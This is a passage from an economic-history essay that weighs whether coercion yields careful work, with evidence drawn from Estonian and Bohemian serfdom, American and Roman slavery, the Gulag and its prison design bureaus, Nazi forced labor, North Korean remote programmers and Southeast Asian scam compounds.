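| 1657 | 240 | 24.1 | 0.5 |
| 1710–12 | 460 | 27.5 | 2.2 |

The last column converts Raster's estimates to a common scale, where a standard deviation is the amount by which manors typically differed. Manors that lost more people demanded more work after all three plagues, as Domar would expect, but the increase was only 2 or 3 percent of the average after the first two plagues and about 8 percent after the third. When Raster uses recorded deaths to isolate the population loss caused by the last plague, the estimated increase is about 5 days, or a fifth of the average, though the data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to about 10 days.

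Average labor dues in the table more than tripled between 1638 and 1688, while Estonia's population was growing from about 75,000 after the first plague toward 400,000 at the end of the century. The records for the two dates cover different sets of manors, which may account for part of the increase. Still, the largest increase in coercion seems to have come when labor was becoming more plentiful, which scarcity does not explain. Scarcity helps explain why one manor demanded more than its neighbor, but the general level of dues probably depended more on the landlords' power and on what they could earn from grain.

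Raster attributes the results to the serfs' lack of alternatives. The landlords spoke a different language from the peasants, controlled access to the towns and returned one another's runaways. The plague hit the towns about as hard as the countryside, so the towns must have had vacant jobs, but serfs could seldom reach them. After the landlords abolished serfdom in 1816–19 but kept the labor dues, peasants had more freedom to move, and those who did chose manors where they owed, on average, 2.3 fewer days per Haken than at the ones they left.

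Raster credits Domar with the idea that the Black Death caused serfdom in eastern Europe. But in the 1969 text, Domar blamed Russia's wars and conquests and discussed the Black Death mainly as a case he couldn't explain. The Estonian plagues therefore support a stronger claim than he made, at least where landlords could close off every exit.

### Villages in Bohemia

Klein and colleagues instead compare villages that lived under the same laws at the same time. They use a 1757 tax register covering 11,336 serf villages in Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic. About 84 percent of the villages owed their lord labor. The average village had 13 households and owed 27 days of labor a week. The amount of land per household varied widely, largely because of decisions the villages' founders had made centuries earlier. Serfs needed their lord's consent to leave, and both lords and villagers resisted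 dividing farms, so people could not simply move to where land was plentiful.

Something the register doesn't record, such as the crops a lord grew, might have affected both land per household and labor dues. To guard against this, the three economists matched 5,199 of the villages to a register from 1654 and used land per household in that year to predict land per household in 1757. They also allowed for differences between estates, since each lord ran his differently.

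Villages with more land per household owed more labor. Where land was scarcest, 10 percent more land per household was associated with nearly 4 percent more days of human labor. The effect shrank as land became more plentiful and disappeared at about 60 *strych*, or 17 hectares, per household, which is more than most villages had. When Klein and colleagues count the work of the serfs' horses and oxen as well, the effect is at least two and a half times as large.

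They suggest that animals made the difference because a lord could more easily see whether a team had turned up than whether a man had. This would support Barzel's view that coercion works best where checking is easy, though they can't confirm it with their statistics.

Labor dues might rise with land simply because the law classed Bohemian serfs by the size of their farms. Full peasants owed the most days and were the only ones who owed animals. A village of large farms would therefore owe more work than a village of cottagers even if no lord worried about a shortage of workers. In that case the labor was partly a rent that rose with the size of the farm. The Estonian figures avoid this problem because Raster measures days per unit of land, and they still show a modest effect.

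Bohemian towns offered serfs little escape. In an earlier version of the study, also called *Was Domar Right?*, Klein and Ogilvie (2017) found evidence that these towns were too weak to reduce coercion much. Only 3 or 4 percent of Bohemians lived in towns of more than 5,000 people in the late eighteenth century, compared with 17 to 19 percent of western Europeans. Lords owned many of the smaller towns, and 43 percent of serfs lived on estates with no town at all.

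The studies of Estonia and Bohemia measure how many days of work serfs owed, not how well they did it. Bohemian lords used forced labor for unskilled tasks that were easy to monitor, and hired servants and laborers, often their own serfs, for tasks that needed more care or skill. A serf might have worked two unpaid days in his lord's fields and earned wages from him for more careful work in the same week. Fenoaltea thought that an owner who used pain to drive a man in one job would lose his goodwill in the next. These lords seem to have thought the risk worth taking, or to have found that unpaid field work damaged goodwill less than whipping did.

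## Did slaveholders use force for simple work and rewards for skilled work?

The Bohemian lords who compelled unskilled field work and paid wages for careful work roughly followed the pattern Fenoaltea expected of slaveowners. Slavery is a better test of that pattern because owners had more power over slaves than lords had over serfs, and many planters in the American South recorded what each person did each day. In its simplest form, the pattern is force in the fields and rewards in the workshop and the counting house. Owners often did behave that way, but they would also have done so if they used force where they could check the work, as Barzel argued, or on people with nowhere else to go, as Chwe argued. The most useful cases are those where these explanations predict different behavior.

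### Gangs and tasks

Gang labor relied most heavily on force. The historian Daniel Littlefield, in *The Varieties of Slave Labor*, describes how planters broke cultivation into simple steps that field hands performed in unison. A white overseer or a Black driver, a foreman who was usually a slave himself, set the pace and carried a whip. When Olmsted rode at a canter through lines of field hands, none of them looked up. Gang labor perhaps began with sugar in Barbados, and planters later used it for tobacco and cotton.

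Fenoaltea imagined that the owner of a Roman vineyard might hire an outside gang to dig ditches, to keep the goodwill of his own slaves. Sugar planters in the British Caribbean also did something similar. Radburn and Roberts describe their "jobbing gangs", slaves whom planters hired from other owners, mainly to dig the holes for planting cane. This was among the most exhausting jobs for slaves anywhere in the Americas. But the planters' motive seems to have been different. They wanted to grow more sugar without buying more slaves, whose price was rising in the late eighteenth century.

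Rice is harder for Fenoaltea to explain. On the coast of South Carolina and Georgia, slaves built dikes and canals with hand tools and weeded wet, mosquito-ridden fields, work that Littlefield considers harder and more dangerous than growing tobacco. If exhausting work is best done under the whip, planters should have driven gangs through the rice fields, but they used the task system, which gave slaves free time at the end of the day.

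This is partly because the work was easy to check, since an overseer could measure a quarter of an acre in the evening without watching anyone all day. But he could weigh a basket of cotton just as easily, and inland cotton planters still kept people picking until dark, however much they had picked.

Littlefield thinks the most reasonable explanation is that early planters needed slaves to feed themselves and gave them time to do it. Once the plantations were established, planters could not take all of that time back, because the extra labor wasn't worth the struggle. James Henry Hammond, a South Carolina planter, tried with great brutality to replace tasks with gangs, but compromised because he couldn't grow crops if he spent his time punishing people and hunting runaways. Other planters remarked that slaves were less likely to run away from something they were building or growing for themselves.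 Slaves' ability to resist and escape limited the use of force even in simple work that was easy to measure. This supports the view that alternatives matter, although the alternative here was flight rather than another job.

The task system did not end whipping. In 1858 another South Carolina planter, John Edwin Fripp, noted that he had whipped nearly all his cotton pickers because they would not cover more than one task's ground in a day.

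### How productive the gangs were

Fogel and Engerman thought the gang worked like an assembly line, with a pace that every hand had to match. Fogel estimated that slaves in gangs on plantations with more than about 15 slaves were over 70 percent more productive than free farmers or slaves on small plantations, and that these larger plantations produced 39 percent more than free farms from the same land, labor and capital. He attributed the difference to harder work per hour, since he believed that gang slaves worked fewer hours than free farmers. Olmstead and Rhode (2008), in *Biological Innovation and Productivity Growth in the Antebellum Cotton Economy*, report these figures and question the explanation.

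One objection concerns how economists count women. In a preliminary draft, *Slave Productivity in Cotton Picking*, Olmstead and Rhode (2020) quote the economic historian Gavin Wright, who showed that the usual method reduces the count of slave women's labor by about 30 percent. Suppose ten men and ten women grow a crop worth 100. If they count as 20 workers, each produces 5. If they count as 17, each produces 5.9, which is 18 percent more, though the people and the crop are the same. Free farms get no such boost, because the method leaves free women out of the labor force. When Wright counted all working-age slaves equally, only middle-sized plantations in the Southwest kept any advantage. The right weight depends on how much women produced, and estimates range from about half as much as men to more than men.

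Larger plantations may also have had better land. Olmstead and Rhode found that plantations with more pickers gathered more cotton per person, but the difference disappeared when they compared the same plantation in different years. They also read hundreds of plantation books and found almost nobody at the time praising gang labor for its productivity.

High output would not make slavery efficient. In *One Giant Leap*, Hornbeck and Logan (2025) count the costs to enslaved people and conclude that emancipation produced large gains for the whole economy. They acknowledge that these costs are hard to measure and that estimates vary widely.

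Owners plainly used force in simple work, so the dispute over efficiency matters less to that question. If Fogel's figures are roughly right, Barzel's explanation that slaves could not refuse the pace still accounts for them. If Wright is correct, owners gained much less from driving people in gangs than they probably supposed.

### Whips and prizes at the weigh-in

Enslaved people picked cotton individually rather than in gangs, and an overseer weighed each person's cotton at the end of the day. According to a Mississippi doctor's account from the 1830s, which Olmstead and Rhode quote, the overseer then called out the people who had brought in less than their usual weight and listened to their reasons. If he was not satisfied, he gave them ten, twenty or fifty lashes.

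Planters offered rewards too. Fogel and Engerman describe daily and weekly races with prizes for the best team and the best picker, but Olmstead and Rhode found that such contests were far less common than the literature suggests. Littlefield mentions extra food or drink, clothing and sometimes a little money for people who did better than average. Most pickers probably faced the threat of the whip far more often than the chance of a prize.

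Picking cotton also required some care. The plant has thorny burrs, and a hasty picker brings in leaves and dirt with the cotton. Masters whipped people for this "trashy" picking as well as for light baskets, though Fenoaltea's account suggests they should avoid using pain to enforce quality. Barzel's account explains these whippings better, because the overseer could see the dirt that same evening and knew whose basket it was in. Fenoaltea could answer that dirty cotton was a small loss compared with a damaged vine. The whippings also show only that masters thought fear was worth trying, not that it made anyone pick more cleanly.

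### Better seed or more force?

The average slave picked about 28 pounds of upland cotton a day in 1801 and 114 pounds in 1862. Upland cotton was the common short-fibered kind that planters grew away from the coast. Olmstead and Rhode calculated these averages from the records of 142 plantations, including 704,800 daily entries for individual slaves. Historians agree that picking rates rose but disagree about why.

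The historian Edward Baptist (2015), in *Correcting an Incorrect "Corrective"*, argues that the ultimate cause was torture, though he allows that better seed probably helped. Drawing on the testimony of former slaves, he says planters set each picker a minimum weight, whipped those who fell short, and raised the minimum for those who exceeded it. *A Punishing System*, an online exhibit by the Searchable Museum, similarly says that slaveholders raised a quota the day after someone met it. It also says that each person had to fill three to five sacks of 75 to 100 pounds a day. That is at least 225 pounds, about twice the average in the plantation records for 1862.

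Olmstead and Rhode attribute most of the increase to new varieties of cotton. In 1806 a visitor to Mexico City obtained seed that planters near Natchez, Mississippi, adapted to local conditions. Breeders crossed Mexican cotton with local types and were selling improved hybrids by the late 1820s. The cotton hung out of the new plants' large bolls, so pickers could gather it faster. Picking rates rose most in the newer western states, where breeders developed most of these varieties. Rates there rose from 42 pounds a day in 1811 to 125 in 1862, and from 39 to 84 in the older Atlantic states.

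Breeders of Sea Island cotton, a long-fibered species that grew along the coast, wanted finer fiber, and picking rates for the crop hardly changed over the whole period. Olmstead and Rhode reason that if planters had become better at forcing people to work, these rates should have risen too. Baptist replies that Sea Island planters used the task system, with quotas fixed by custom, so the comparison can't separate the effect of seed from the effect of how planters managed labor.

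The sociologist John Clegg replied in the comments under Baptist's post that planters generally set individual tasks for picking in both regions. He added that Sea Island planters recorded the weight of cotton each person picked per day, which would be odd if nobody meant to increase it. But he agreed that Baptist's explanation was possible and that historians needed to learn more about how the Sea Island harvest worked.

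Better evidence comes from the same people picking different varieties of cotton. On the Stirling plantation in Louisiana in 1847, 58 slaves picked a variety called Mastodon on four of 86 days. After adjusting for the picker and the time of the season, Olmstead and Rhode found that the slaves picked 32 percent more on those days. The evidence covers only one plantation and four days of picking Mastodon, but suddenly more effective whipping is very unlikely to explain the difference.

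Freed people also picked cotton quickly. On another Louisiana plantation, Oakland, slaves averaged 74 pounds a day in October in the 1810s. In October 1866, 20 freed men and women there averaged 157 pounds over two days. Clegg adds that early twentieth-century sharecroppers, who kept part of the crop and were not whipped, picked 25 to 50 percent more per day than slaves had in 1860, using the same simple methods. High picking rates therefore didn't require a whip, but this doesn't prove that rewards got more effort than the whip did, because the sharecroppers may have had even better cotton.

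Clegg also asks why planters in 1800 would have accepted a quarter of the later output if more violence was all they needed to increase it. Slaveowners were already very violent then, so Baptist would have to show that they became much better at using violence over the next sixty years. Clegg notes that Baptist's data on quotas come from a single plantation. Olmstead and Rhode (2018), in *Cotton, slavery, and the new history of capitalism*, accuse Baptist of mishandling the historical evidence more generally.

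The evidence favors better seed as the main cause of the increase in cotton picking. Force may still have kept people picking close to their limit throughout the period, while better plants raised the limit. Former slaves' memories of rising quotas and whippings would then be accurate, even though seed explains most of the extra cotton. We can't learn much from picking about whether force works for skilled labor, but it does show that rising output under coercion is weak evidence that coercion caused the rise.

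### Artisans, drivers and servants

Slaves also did skilled work, though historians disagree about how many did. Fogel and Engerman claimed that about a quarter of male slaves in the United States had skilled or semi-skilled jobs. Their critics estimated that 97 percent of male slaves did unskilled field work. Temin, who sides with the critics, says that American slaves did not hold responsible or skilled jobs.

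The claim that slaveholders used force for simple work and rewards for skilled work is too strong. Littlefield describes eighteenth-century planters who relied on slaves as carpenters, blacksmiths, boatmen, coopers and seamstresses. One observer wrote that the planters made it a rule never to pay for a lock, hinge or nail that their own people could make. Thomas Jefferson owned a French-trained cook, and in the nineteenth century slaves worked at the Tredegar Iron Works in Richmond. By then skilled workers were probably a smaller share of slaves, because planters could more easily buy what their own artisans had once made. But even 3 percent of enslaved men of working age would have been tens of thousands of people.

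The low share of slaves in skilled work is also poor evidence that they could not do it under coercion, because the law kept many of them from learning. Under Virginia's 1848 code, a white person who gathered slaves or free Black people to teach them to read could be jailed for up to six months. Slaveholders feared that educated slaves would lead revolts.

Littlefield thinks skill gave slaves some leverage. Artisans were scarce and expensive, and an owner who treated one badly risked his running away. This is close to Chwe's argument about outside options, and it also fits Fenoaltea's argument, since most of these crafts needed care.

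The drivers on rice plantations are a clearer case of rewards for careful work. They decided when to flood, drain and harvest the fields, and a bad decision could ruin the crop. They often knew more about rice than the overseers, and some planters did without overseers. In return, a driver was entitled to other slaves' help with his own crops or business. An owner who knew less than his driver could hardly have told whether a bad decision or bad weather had ruined a crop, so both Fenoaltea and Barzel would expect him to rely on rewards.

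The treatment of domestic servants fits less well with Fenoaltea's prediction that owners would reward them. Washing clothes meant boiling them with caustic soap without ruining them or scalding anyone, and cooking over a hearth took experience. Some servants did have better food and clothing. But they worked under constant scrutiny, and Littlefield says that mistakes could provoke a master or mistress who was merely having a bad day. The mistress could watch the work closely, which in Barzel's terms makes punishment easier to use, though some of the punishment probably had nothing to do with getting better work.

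Owners also used rewards for simple work. The slaves for hire in Brazil, who made fixed weekly payments to their owners, were not mainly craftsmen. Temin reports that almost all the slaves in Rio de Janeiro were unskilled, yet some earned enough to buy their wives' freedom, though usually not their own. Carrying loads takes little care, but an owner can't follow a man around the city all day, so the difficulty of supervision is enough to explain these arrangements.

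### Rome and the prospect of freedom

Slaves in ancient Rome did many kinds of skilled work. They managed estates and traded for their owners, and some taught or practiced medicine. Cato the Elder, a Roman politician, educated slaves for a year and then sold them at a profit. Temin explains slaves' skilled work by their good chance of becoming free.

Freedom was also worth more in Rome than in the American South. A freed slave usually became a Roman citizen, and his children bore little stigma. He took his former owner's family name, so strangers knew which family he was connected to, and he often went on doing business with that family. Roman owners usually let slaves build up a fund, the *peculium*, which a slave could use to buy his freedom. Some freedmen became rich, and many recorded on their tombstones that they had once been slaves. A few poor free men even sold themselves into slavery,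 hoping to advance.

Temin compares how often owners freed slaves in different places. The last column below converts his figures into the chance that a 25-year-old slave who lived to 50 would be free by then, if the rate stayed the same.

| Place and period | Slaves freed in five years | Chance of freedom between 25 and 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Early Roman Empire (an assumption) | 10% | 41% |
| Louisiana, early nineteenth century | about 1% | 5% |
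| United States, 1850 | about 0.2% | 1% |

The Roman figure is an assumption the historian Walter Scheidel made for a population model, since nobody has a count of Roman manumissions. The American figures cover slaves of all ages, so the comparison is rough. But the gap is so large that it would remain even if the Roman figure were several times too high. In Louisiana, most of the freed adults were women and many of the others freed were children under ten, so freedom there probably often came through family ties rather than as a reward for good work.

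The surviving census returns from Roman Egypt list no male household slaves older than 32. Temin takes this as a sign that owners had freed them by then, because early death alone would not explain their absence. Roman law also limited the proportion of slaves an owner could free in his will. This may have strengthened the incentive to work hard, since slaves have no reason to work harder for freedom if everyone will get it.

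Temin gives the example of a slave who manages an estate, who can blame a bad year on luck and will resent being beaten for it. The example combines Fenoaltea's point about resentment with the difficulty of telling neglect from luck. The Roman evidence doesn't separate these two explanations, because the jobs that were hard to observe also tended to need care. *Slavery and Information* reports that owners freed more slaves in those jobs. Field slaves on Roman estates were easier to supervise, and Temin thinks their lives may have been much like those of American slaves.

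Athens makes it less clear that citizenship was essential. Temin says Greek owners seldom freed slaves, and freed slaves never became full members of the community. But slaves in Athens also ran workshops and handled money. Rafael Guthmann, in *La economía de la esclavitud grecorromana*, says manumission was common enough in the Greek and Roman world to affect what slaves expected, and mentions Pasion, a former slave who became one of the richest bankers in Athens. Slaves could also share in profits, which may have been reward enough for some.

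*The Economics of Greco-Roman Slavery*, a 2025 study by Guthmann and Scheidel that Guthmann summarizes in an article, asks why an unskilled slave cost only 150 to 200 days of an unskilled worker's wages in Athens in the fourth century BC, but about 1,000 days' wages in Egypt under the early Roman Empire. In their model, an owner who takes more of what a slave produces gives him less reason to work and has to spend more on supervision. The number of free supervisors is limited, so as slaves become more numerous, owners have to use slaves as supervisors, who need bonuses, a share of the profits or the promise of freedom to do the job well. This makes each additional slave less valuable.

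This fits both Athens and Egypt. Slaves made up at least half of the Athenian workforce, and military service took many citizens away. In Egypt, slaves were less than a tenth of the workforce, and free supervisors were plentiful. Guthmann estimates that a slave earned his owner a return of 12 to 16 percent a year in Athens, after allowing for death, escape and manumission, and about 10 percent in Egypt.

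The evidence supports Barzel's emphasis on the cost of supervision, but two societies are a weak test. Daily wages in Athens ranged from half a drachma to one and a half. Even at the lowest wage, a slave would have cost 360 to 500 days' wages, well below the Egyptian price. Cheap captives could also explain why Athens had many slaves at low prices. Scheidel (2005) argued that high wages and low slave prices caused slavery to expand in classical Greece and Republican Rome. Both explanations could be true, since a plentiful supply lowers prices whatever supervision costs. The model also suggests that a slave system needs some people who enforce it willingly, and that these people become more expensive as the system grows.

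### Workers who could not quit

Hanes explains where slaves worked by the cost of replacing free workers who quit, which he calls turnover cost. It includes the work that goes undone while the employer looks for someone else. This explanation does not depend on whether the job needed care. His evidence comes from the eighteenth-century British Empire and the American South.

Suppose a free worker costs 100 a year and has a one in five chance of quitting at a bad time. A workshop in town can replace him the next morning and loses only 5, so the risk costs it 1 a year on average. An ironworks in the countryside may lose 60 while it searches for a replacement, so the risk costs it 12. If a slave costs 108 a year, including guards, the workshop will hire a free man and the ironworks will use a slave, even if the two men do the same work.

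Cotton farming seems to fit Hanes's claim that quitting was a serious problem in domestic service, farming and ironworks. According to Olmstead and Rhode, a slave in the early nineteenth century could plant and tend about twice as much cotton as he could pick, so a planter who lost a picker in October would have had cotton left in the field. Hanes also supports his claim by showing that employers in these industries who did not have slaves dealt with turnover in other ways. They used indentured servants, who had signed away their freedom for several years, or employment agencies, or held back part of a worker's pay until later.

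His explanation, which he did not apply to ancient Rome, works less well there. By the usual estimates, Rome had about a million people, up to half of them slaves. An employer there could presumably have found a free worker as a replacement more easily than a planter in Mississippi. Roman owners had other reasons to use slaves, including the legal advantages of slave agents and the supply of captives from wars.

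Turnover costs also explain only why an employer wanted workers who couldn't leave, not how he got good work out of them. Ironworks owners in Maryland and Virginia had a reason to hold slaves by force, because skilled men were hard to replace. But on Fenoaltea's reading, their managers mostly relied on extra pay to get the iron made.

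## Skilled work under compulsion in the Soviet Union, wartime Germany and today

The Soviet Union and Nazi Germany forced people to do work far more technical than most slaves did, including building aircraft and designing rocket engines. Officials and companies in both countries usually estimated that prisoners produced much less than free workers. But most of the prisoners were hungry and exhausted, and many had never done the work before, so the figures don't show how much of the gap came from the use of force.

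### Food, bonuses and wages in the Gulag

The Gulag was the agency that ran the Soviet labor camps. Its planners hoped that close supervision would make prisoners as productive as free workers, according to the economist Paul Gregory. Camps set each prisoner a work quota, called a norm, and usually gave less food to those who fell short. Prisoners who refused to work could lose mail privileges for six months or spend twenty days in isolation.

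Cutting food was often counterproductive, because a man weakened by hunger was even less likely to meet the norm the next day. Camps often set rations for a whole brigade, so one man's sickness could leave the others with less dinner.

The historians Borodkin and Ertz, in *Compensation Versus Coercion in the Soviet GULAG*, found in the Gulag's archives that the camps had combined force with rewards from the beginning. Prisoners who beat their norms could get extra food, boots or a better place to sleep. In some periods they also got time off their sentences, which everyone involved considered one of the most effective incentives. Camp managers wanted the extra output, but the central administration had to worry about losing its workers early, as did slaveowners who let good workers buy their freedom.

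Cash bonuses came to only about two rubles a day, and local managers had reasons to keep them low. When bonuses at Norilsk, a metalworks north of the Arctic Circle, grew faster than planned in the late 1930s, managers took 400 grams of bread out of the basic ration and offered it as a prize instead of money. In the 1940s they held bonuses down to reduce their reported costs, even though the plant was meeting its norms.

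By 1948 Soviet camp officials were complaining that prisoners had too little reason to work. In 1950 the government introduced wages for most prisoners, based on civilian rates but lower. After deductions for food and clothing, Norilsk prisoners received about 225 rubles a month, roughly 15 percent of what civilians earned in comparable jobs.

Output rose after that. In the Vorkuta coal camps, each worker produced 7 percent more per day in the second half of 1950 than in the first, and camp shops sold five times as much food. Norilsk officials reported that skilled prisoners in particular worked much more efficiently. Across 13 regions, the share of prisoners who missed their norms fell from 32 to 21 percent between the first and second quarters of 1951.

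The regional figures are weak evidence for the effect of wages, because prisoners were earning wages in both quarters and outdoor work is easier in spring than in winter. The officials who praised the reform had also asked for it. In their review, they admitted that prisoners often kept the production records and falsified them, sometimes because criminal gangs threatened them. Wages gave prisoners another reason to fake work, a practice they called *tufta*.

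Even with wages, prisoners missed their work norms more often than civilians did. In 1951, 27 percent of the prisoners working for the interior ministry fell short, compared with 11 percent of its civilian workers. At one hydroelectric project the figures were 69 and 8 percent. The true gap was probably larger, because the camps lowered norms for some weak prisoners and some of the reported work was fake.

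In the first half of 1954 the camps also spent 46 million rubles of the prisoners' own money to cover a deficit, and Borodkin and Ertz suspect that the camps never paid the prisoners that money. Cole's findings on Louisiana suggest that a promise of freedom is worth less when no court can enforce it, and the same was presumably true of promised wages in the Gulag.

### The prison design bureaus

The Soviet secret police held some engineers and scientists in prison design bureaus known as *sharashkas*, where they worked indoors and ate better than camp inmates. Engineers who refused to cooperate could end up in an ordinary camp, while those who solved their assigned problems could hope for release.

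Some of the results were impressive. The aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev and his team developed the Tu-2 bomber as prisoners, and the government released him in 1941. Sergei Korolev, who later led the Soviet space program, nearly died in a gold-mining camp before the police moved him to Tupolev's bureau. Prisoners at an aircraft factory in Kazan improved a fighter engine and developed rocket engines, which they fitted to the Pe-2 bomber.

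Van der Linden thought coercion could hardly make anyone more creative. The design bureaus' work is consistent with his view, because the police had arrested people who were already creative. Many of them loved engineering, and during the war many wanted their country to win, whatever they thought of the police. We can't compare their work with what they would have done in the same years had they been free. Tupolev designed successful aircraft both before his arrest and after his release.

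Officials could also test what they received. A test flight could show them that a wing was bad even if they didn't understand its design. It was harder to find out what an engineer knew but had not told them. In the novel *In the First Circle* by Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who served part of his sentence in a bureau near Moscow, a prisoner burns his design for a telephone scrambler, then offers to recreate it in return for his freedom. The story is fiction, but a real engineer who kept his best idea in his head would also have had something to bargain with.

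The Soviet Union also took rocket specialists from Germany in 1946. The armaments minister Ustinov (1951) reported that by October 1951, 166 of them were living with 289 family members on an island in Lake Seliger. They had helped to reconstruct the documents for the German A-4 (V-2) rocket and had designed new rockets. Soviet engineers built and flew copies of the V-2 but never built the Germans' new designs, and they kept the Germans away from most Soviet rocket work. They used them mainly for a task they could check by comparing the drawings with captured V-2s.

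Prisoners also did good work on some building sites. They built the closed towns of the Soviet atomic project between 1946 and 1955, and their buildings were of higher quality than those built in the 1960s and 1970s, according to The Moscow Times' *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb*. The article adds that inmates of the prewar camps were too worn out to have done this work.

### Prisoners in German factories

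Spoerer (2010) estimates in *Forced Labor in the Third Reich* that almost 9 million people were doing forced labor in Germany toward the end of the Second World War. Almost 6 million were foreign civilians, 2.2 million were prisoners of war and about 700,000 were concentration camp prisoners. Western European civilians generally earned German wages, while Poles and Soviet civilians took home a few marks a week or less.

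The SS, which ran the concentration camps, rented prisoners to companies for 4 marks a day, or 6 if they were skilled. *Did Firms Profit from Concentration Camp Labour* (Spoerer, 2020) compares these fees with German wages. A prisoner was cheaper than a German worker if his hourly output, as a percentage of the German's, was higher than his fee as a percentage of the German's wage.

| Men's work | Fee as a share of the German wage | Estimated output as a share of a German's |
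|---|---|---|
| Skilled metalwork | 45% | 40–60% |
| Semi-skilled metalwork | 36% | 40–60% |
| Unskilled metalwork | 46% | 30–50% |
| Masonry and carpentry on building sites | 56–59% | 28–38% |
| Laboring on building sites | 53% | 28–38% |

Skilled and semi-skilled metalworkers came closest to German workers, and building laborers were among the furthest behind. The building laborers should have come closest if force were simply better suited to heavy, simple work.

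This doesn't refute Fenoaltea, because the two groups lived under very different conditions. Prisoners on construction sites worked outdoors in thin coats and survived only a few months on average. Factory prisoners worked indoors, and their employers had often spent weeks training them, which gave the companies a reason to keep them alive. Spoerer's rule of thumb is that the more skill a job required, the better the prisoner's chance of survival. The estimates are also rough, in part because some of the construction figures come from contractors' accounts with the state, and contractors may have had reason to understate how much work prisoners did.

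At its building site next to Auschwitz, the chemical company IG Farben got the SS to replace sick prisoners with healthy ones. Of about 35,000 people who worked there, between 23,000 and 30,000 died. Unlike a slaveowner, IG Farben lost very little when a worker died, because it could replace him almost for free.

Prisoners of war had low output even in the First World War, when conditions were much less deadly than in the Second. According to *War, Coal, and Forced Labor*, the average prisoner in the Ruhr coal mines produced about 32 percent as much as a regular miner, and violence was not a powerful incentive. Many of the prisoners had presumably never worked in a mine, which would explain part of the difference.

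Hunger also explains much about prisoners' output. By 1943 a German research institute had found that giving Soviet prisoners of war more food raised their output by a larger proportion. IG Farben had proposed rewarding camp prisoners for extra work, and in 1943 the SS introduced a reward scheme that ruled out release. Prisoners at the Auschwitz site received camp money, which bought things like writing paper and toothpowder but not food, and their output did not rise as the company had hoped. In Vorkuta, where wages did buy food, prisoners spent heavily on it and output went up.

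In late 1944 chemical companies in the region concluded that food mattered more than money and decided to feed prisoners according to their output, as the Gulag had done. This would have kept the strong alive at the expense of the weak, but the Red Army arrived soon afterwards.

*Fordism and Unfree Labour* (Hachtmann, 2010) describes groups of women from the Ravensbrück camp who refused to spend the bonus coupons the SS gave them. Rewards mattered more for the *Kapos*, prisoners who supervised other prisoners and could earn substantial bonuses when their group met its quota. Greek and Roman slaveowners also had to reward the slaves they used as supervisors.

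German managers often simplified the work instead of trying to make prisoners do it carefully. On an assembly line, engineers divided a skilled job into a few repeated movements that someone could learn quickly. One aircraft-engine expert argued in 1943 that the line would also show who had stopped working. Much of the care then had to come from the engineers who designed the process and the mechanics who kept the machines running, rather than from the prisoners.

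German firms that used camp prisoners still needed guards. BMW's internal security staff grew by a third when it began using them, and planners of rocket production wanted one guard for every five prisoners. Opel, the carmaker with Germany's most advanced assembly lines, declined to use camp prisoners, mostly because it feared they would make production less efficient.

### Sabotage or exhaustion?

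A bad weld looks much the same whether the welder botched it on purpose, had never learned to weld or was too hungry to keep his hands steady. A former security official estimated after the war that foreign workers in Germany had committed about 6,800 acts of sabotage a year, or roughly one for every thousand of the several million foreign workers there. The security police, though inclined to suspect conspiracies, attributed almost all of these cases to personal motives.

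The estimate covers only the sabotage that officials noticed, and the most successful saboteurs were the least likely to appear in police files. Former prisoners have said that assembly lines gave them many chances to do damage, but they had reason to be proud of resisting and may have exaggerated.

The best-known case is the underground factory where prisoners built V-2 rockets in twelve-hour shifts and thousands died. Some prisoners formed a resistance organization and sabotaged production, and many of the rockets missed their targets. Spoerer mentions the failures alongside the sabotage, but the V-2 was also a new weapon that its engineers were still improving, so nobody can say how many rockets failed because of the prisoners.

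A coercer who can't tell sabotage from exhaustion has the same problem as the owner of the distant shop. If he punishes every bad weld, he will often punish people who were doing their best, but sabotage becomes safe if he punishes none.

### North Korean programmers

North Korea sends programmers abroad, mainly to China and Russia, where they use false identities to get remote jobs with foreign companies. The United Nations experts who monitored sanctions on the country estimated in 2024 that these workers earned between $250 million and $600 million a year. The lowest-paid kept about 10 percent of their earnings and the highest-paid about 30 percent. A group of eleven governments later took over the monitoring and estimated that the workers earned up to $800 million in 2024.

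US prosecutors described the incentives in more detail when they charged 14 North Koreans in December 2024. Two companies had employed at least 130 programmers and told each to earn at least $10,000 a month. The companies also held contests, with bonuses for the people who brought in the most.

A programmer who can earn that much would have excellent alternatives if he could leave, but the state can punish the family he left at home. It is unclear how many of these workers are unwilling, because North Koreans compete for the postings, which pay far more than most jobs at home.

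The position of a North Korean programmer working for a foreign company resembles that of the enslaved carpenter who paid his owner a fixed fee. The company reviews his code and dismisses him if it is poor, so the North Korean state can judge him mostly by the money he sends. But the company checks only part of what he does. In January 2025 the FBI warned that some of these workers had stolen code and data from their employers and demanded money for it after being found out.

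### Scam compounds

Criminal groups in Southeast Asia hold people in guarded compounds and make them defraud strangers online, often by pretending to be romantic partners or investment advisers. The UN human rights office estimated in 2023 that such groups were holding at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia. Many had answered advertisements for ordinary office jobs, and many were well educated and spoke several languages. For a 2025 report on Cambodia, Amnesty International interviewed 58 survivors, and 40 of them described torture or other ill-treatment.

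Survivors have also described earning commission on the money they brought in and being beaten for missing targets. Some workers came willingly and stayed for the pay, so it is hard to say how much of the compounds' income comes from coerced people. No published study compares the two groups.

The scam compounds may be weak evidence that force can produce careful work. Winning a stranger's trust over several weeks takes patience and judgment, but the task may not need much care by Fenoaltea's definition, because carelessness does the boss little harm. A scammer who writes a clumsy message loses one potential victim out of thousands, while a technician who misses a fault can stop a whole plant. The boss can also see how much money each scammer brought in.

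In nearly all these cases, the coercers added rewards to force. The rewards seem to have worked best where workers could use them, as with food in Vorkuta or release from a design bureau. The best technical work also came from people whose results someone could test, by flying an aircraft or reviewing a program. Because rewards and reliable tests usually appeared together, these cases can't show whether a frightened engineer would have done equally good work if it had been tested but not rewarded.

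## What threats and close monitoring do to careful work

Experimenters can separate conditions that occurred together in the Gulag and the German factories. They can frighten people who have eaten and slept, and they can count mistakes that an employer couldn't. If Fenoaltea is right that fear spoils attention, frightened people should make more mistakes than calm people even when every mistake is visible. If coercion fails to produce careful work only because coercers can't see carelessness, frightened people should work well when somebody checks, and calm people should get careless when nobody does.

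### Working under a threat

In a Lyon experiment reported in *When Threat Comes from Within* (Fournier, Pardon Tommasini and colleagues, 2026), students explored a virtual mansion on a computer. In each room they memorized a few letters while judging whether numbers were odd or even. The researchers told them that each room had a "host" who might turn up at any moment. One host was friendly, one would scream at them, and one would steal all their points. No host appeared during the game, so only the expectation of something unpleasant could affect the scores.

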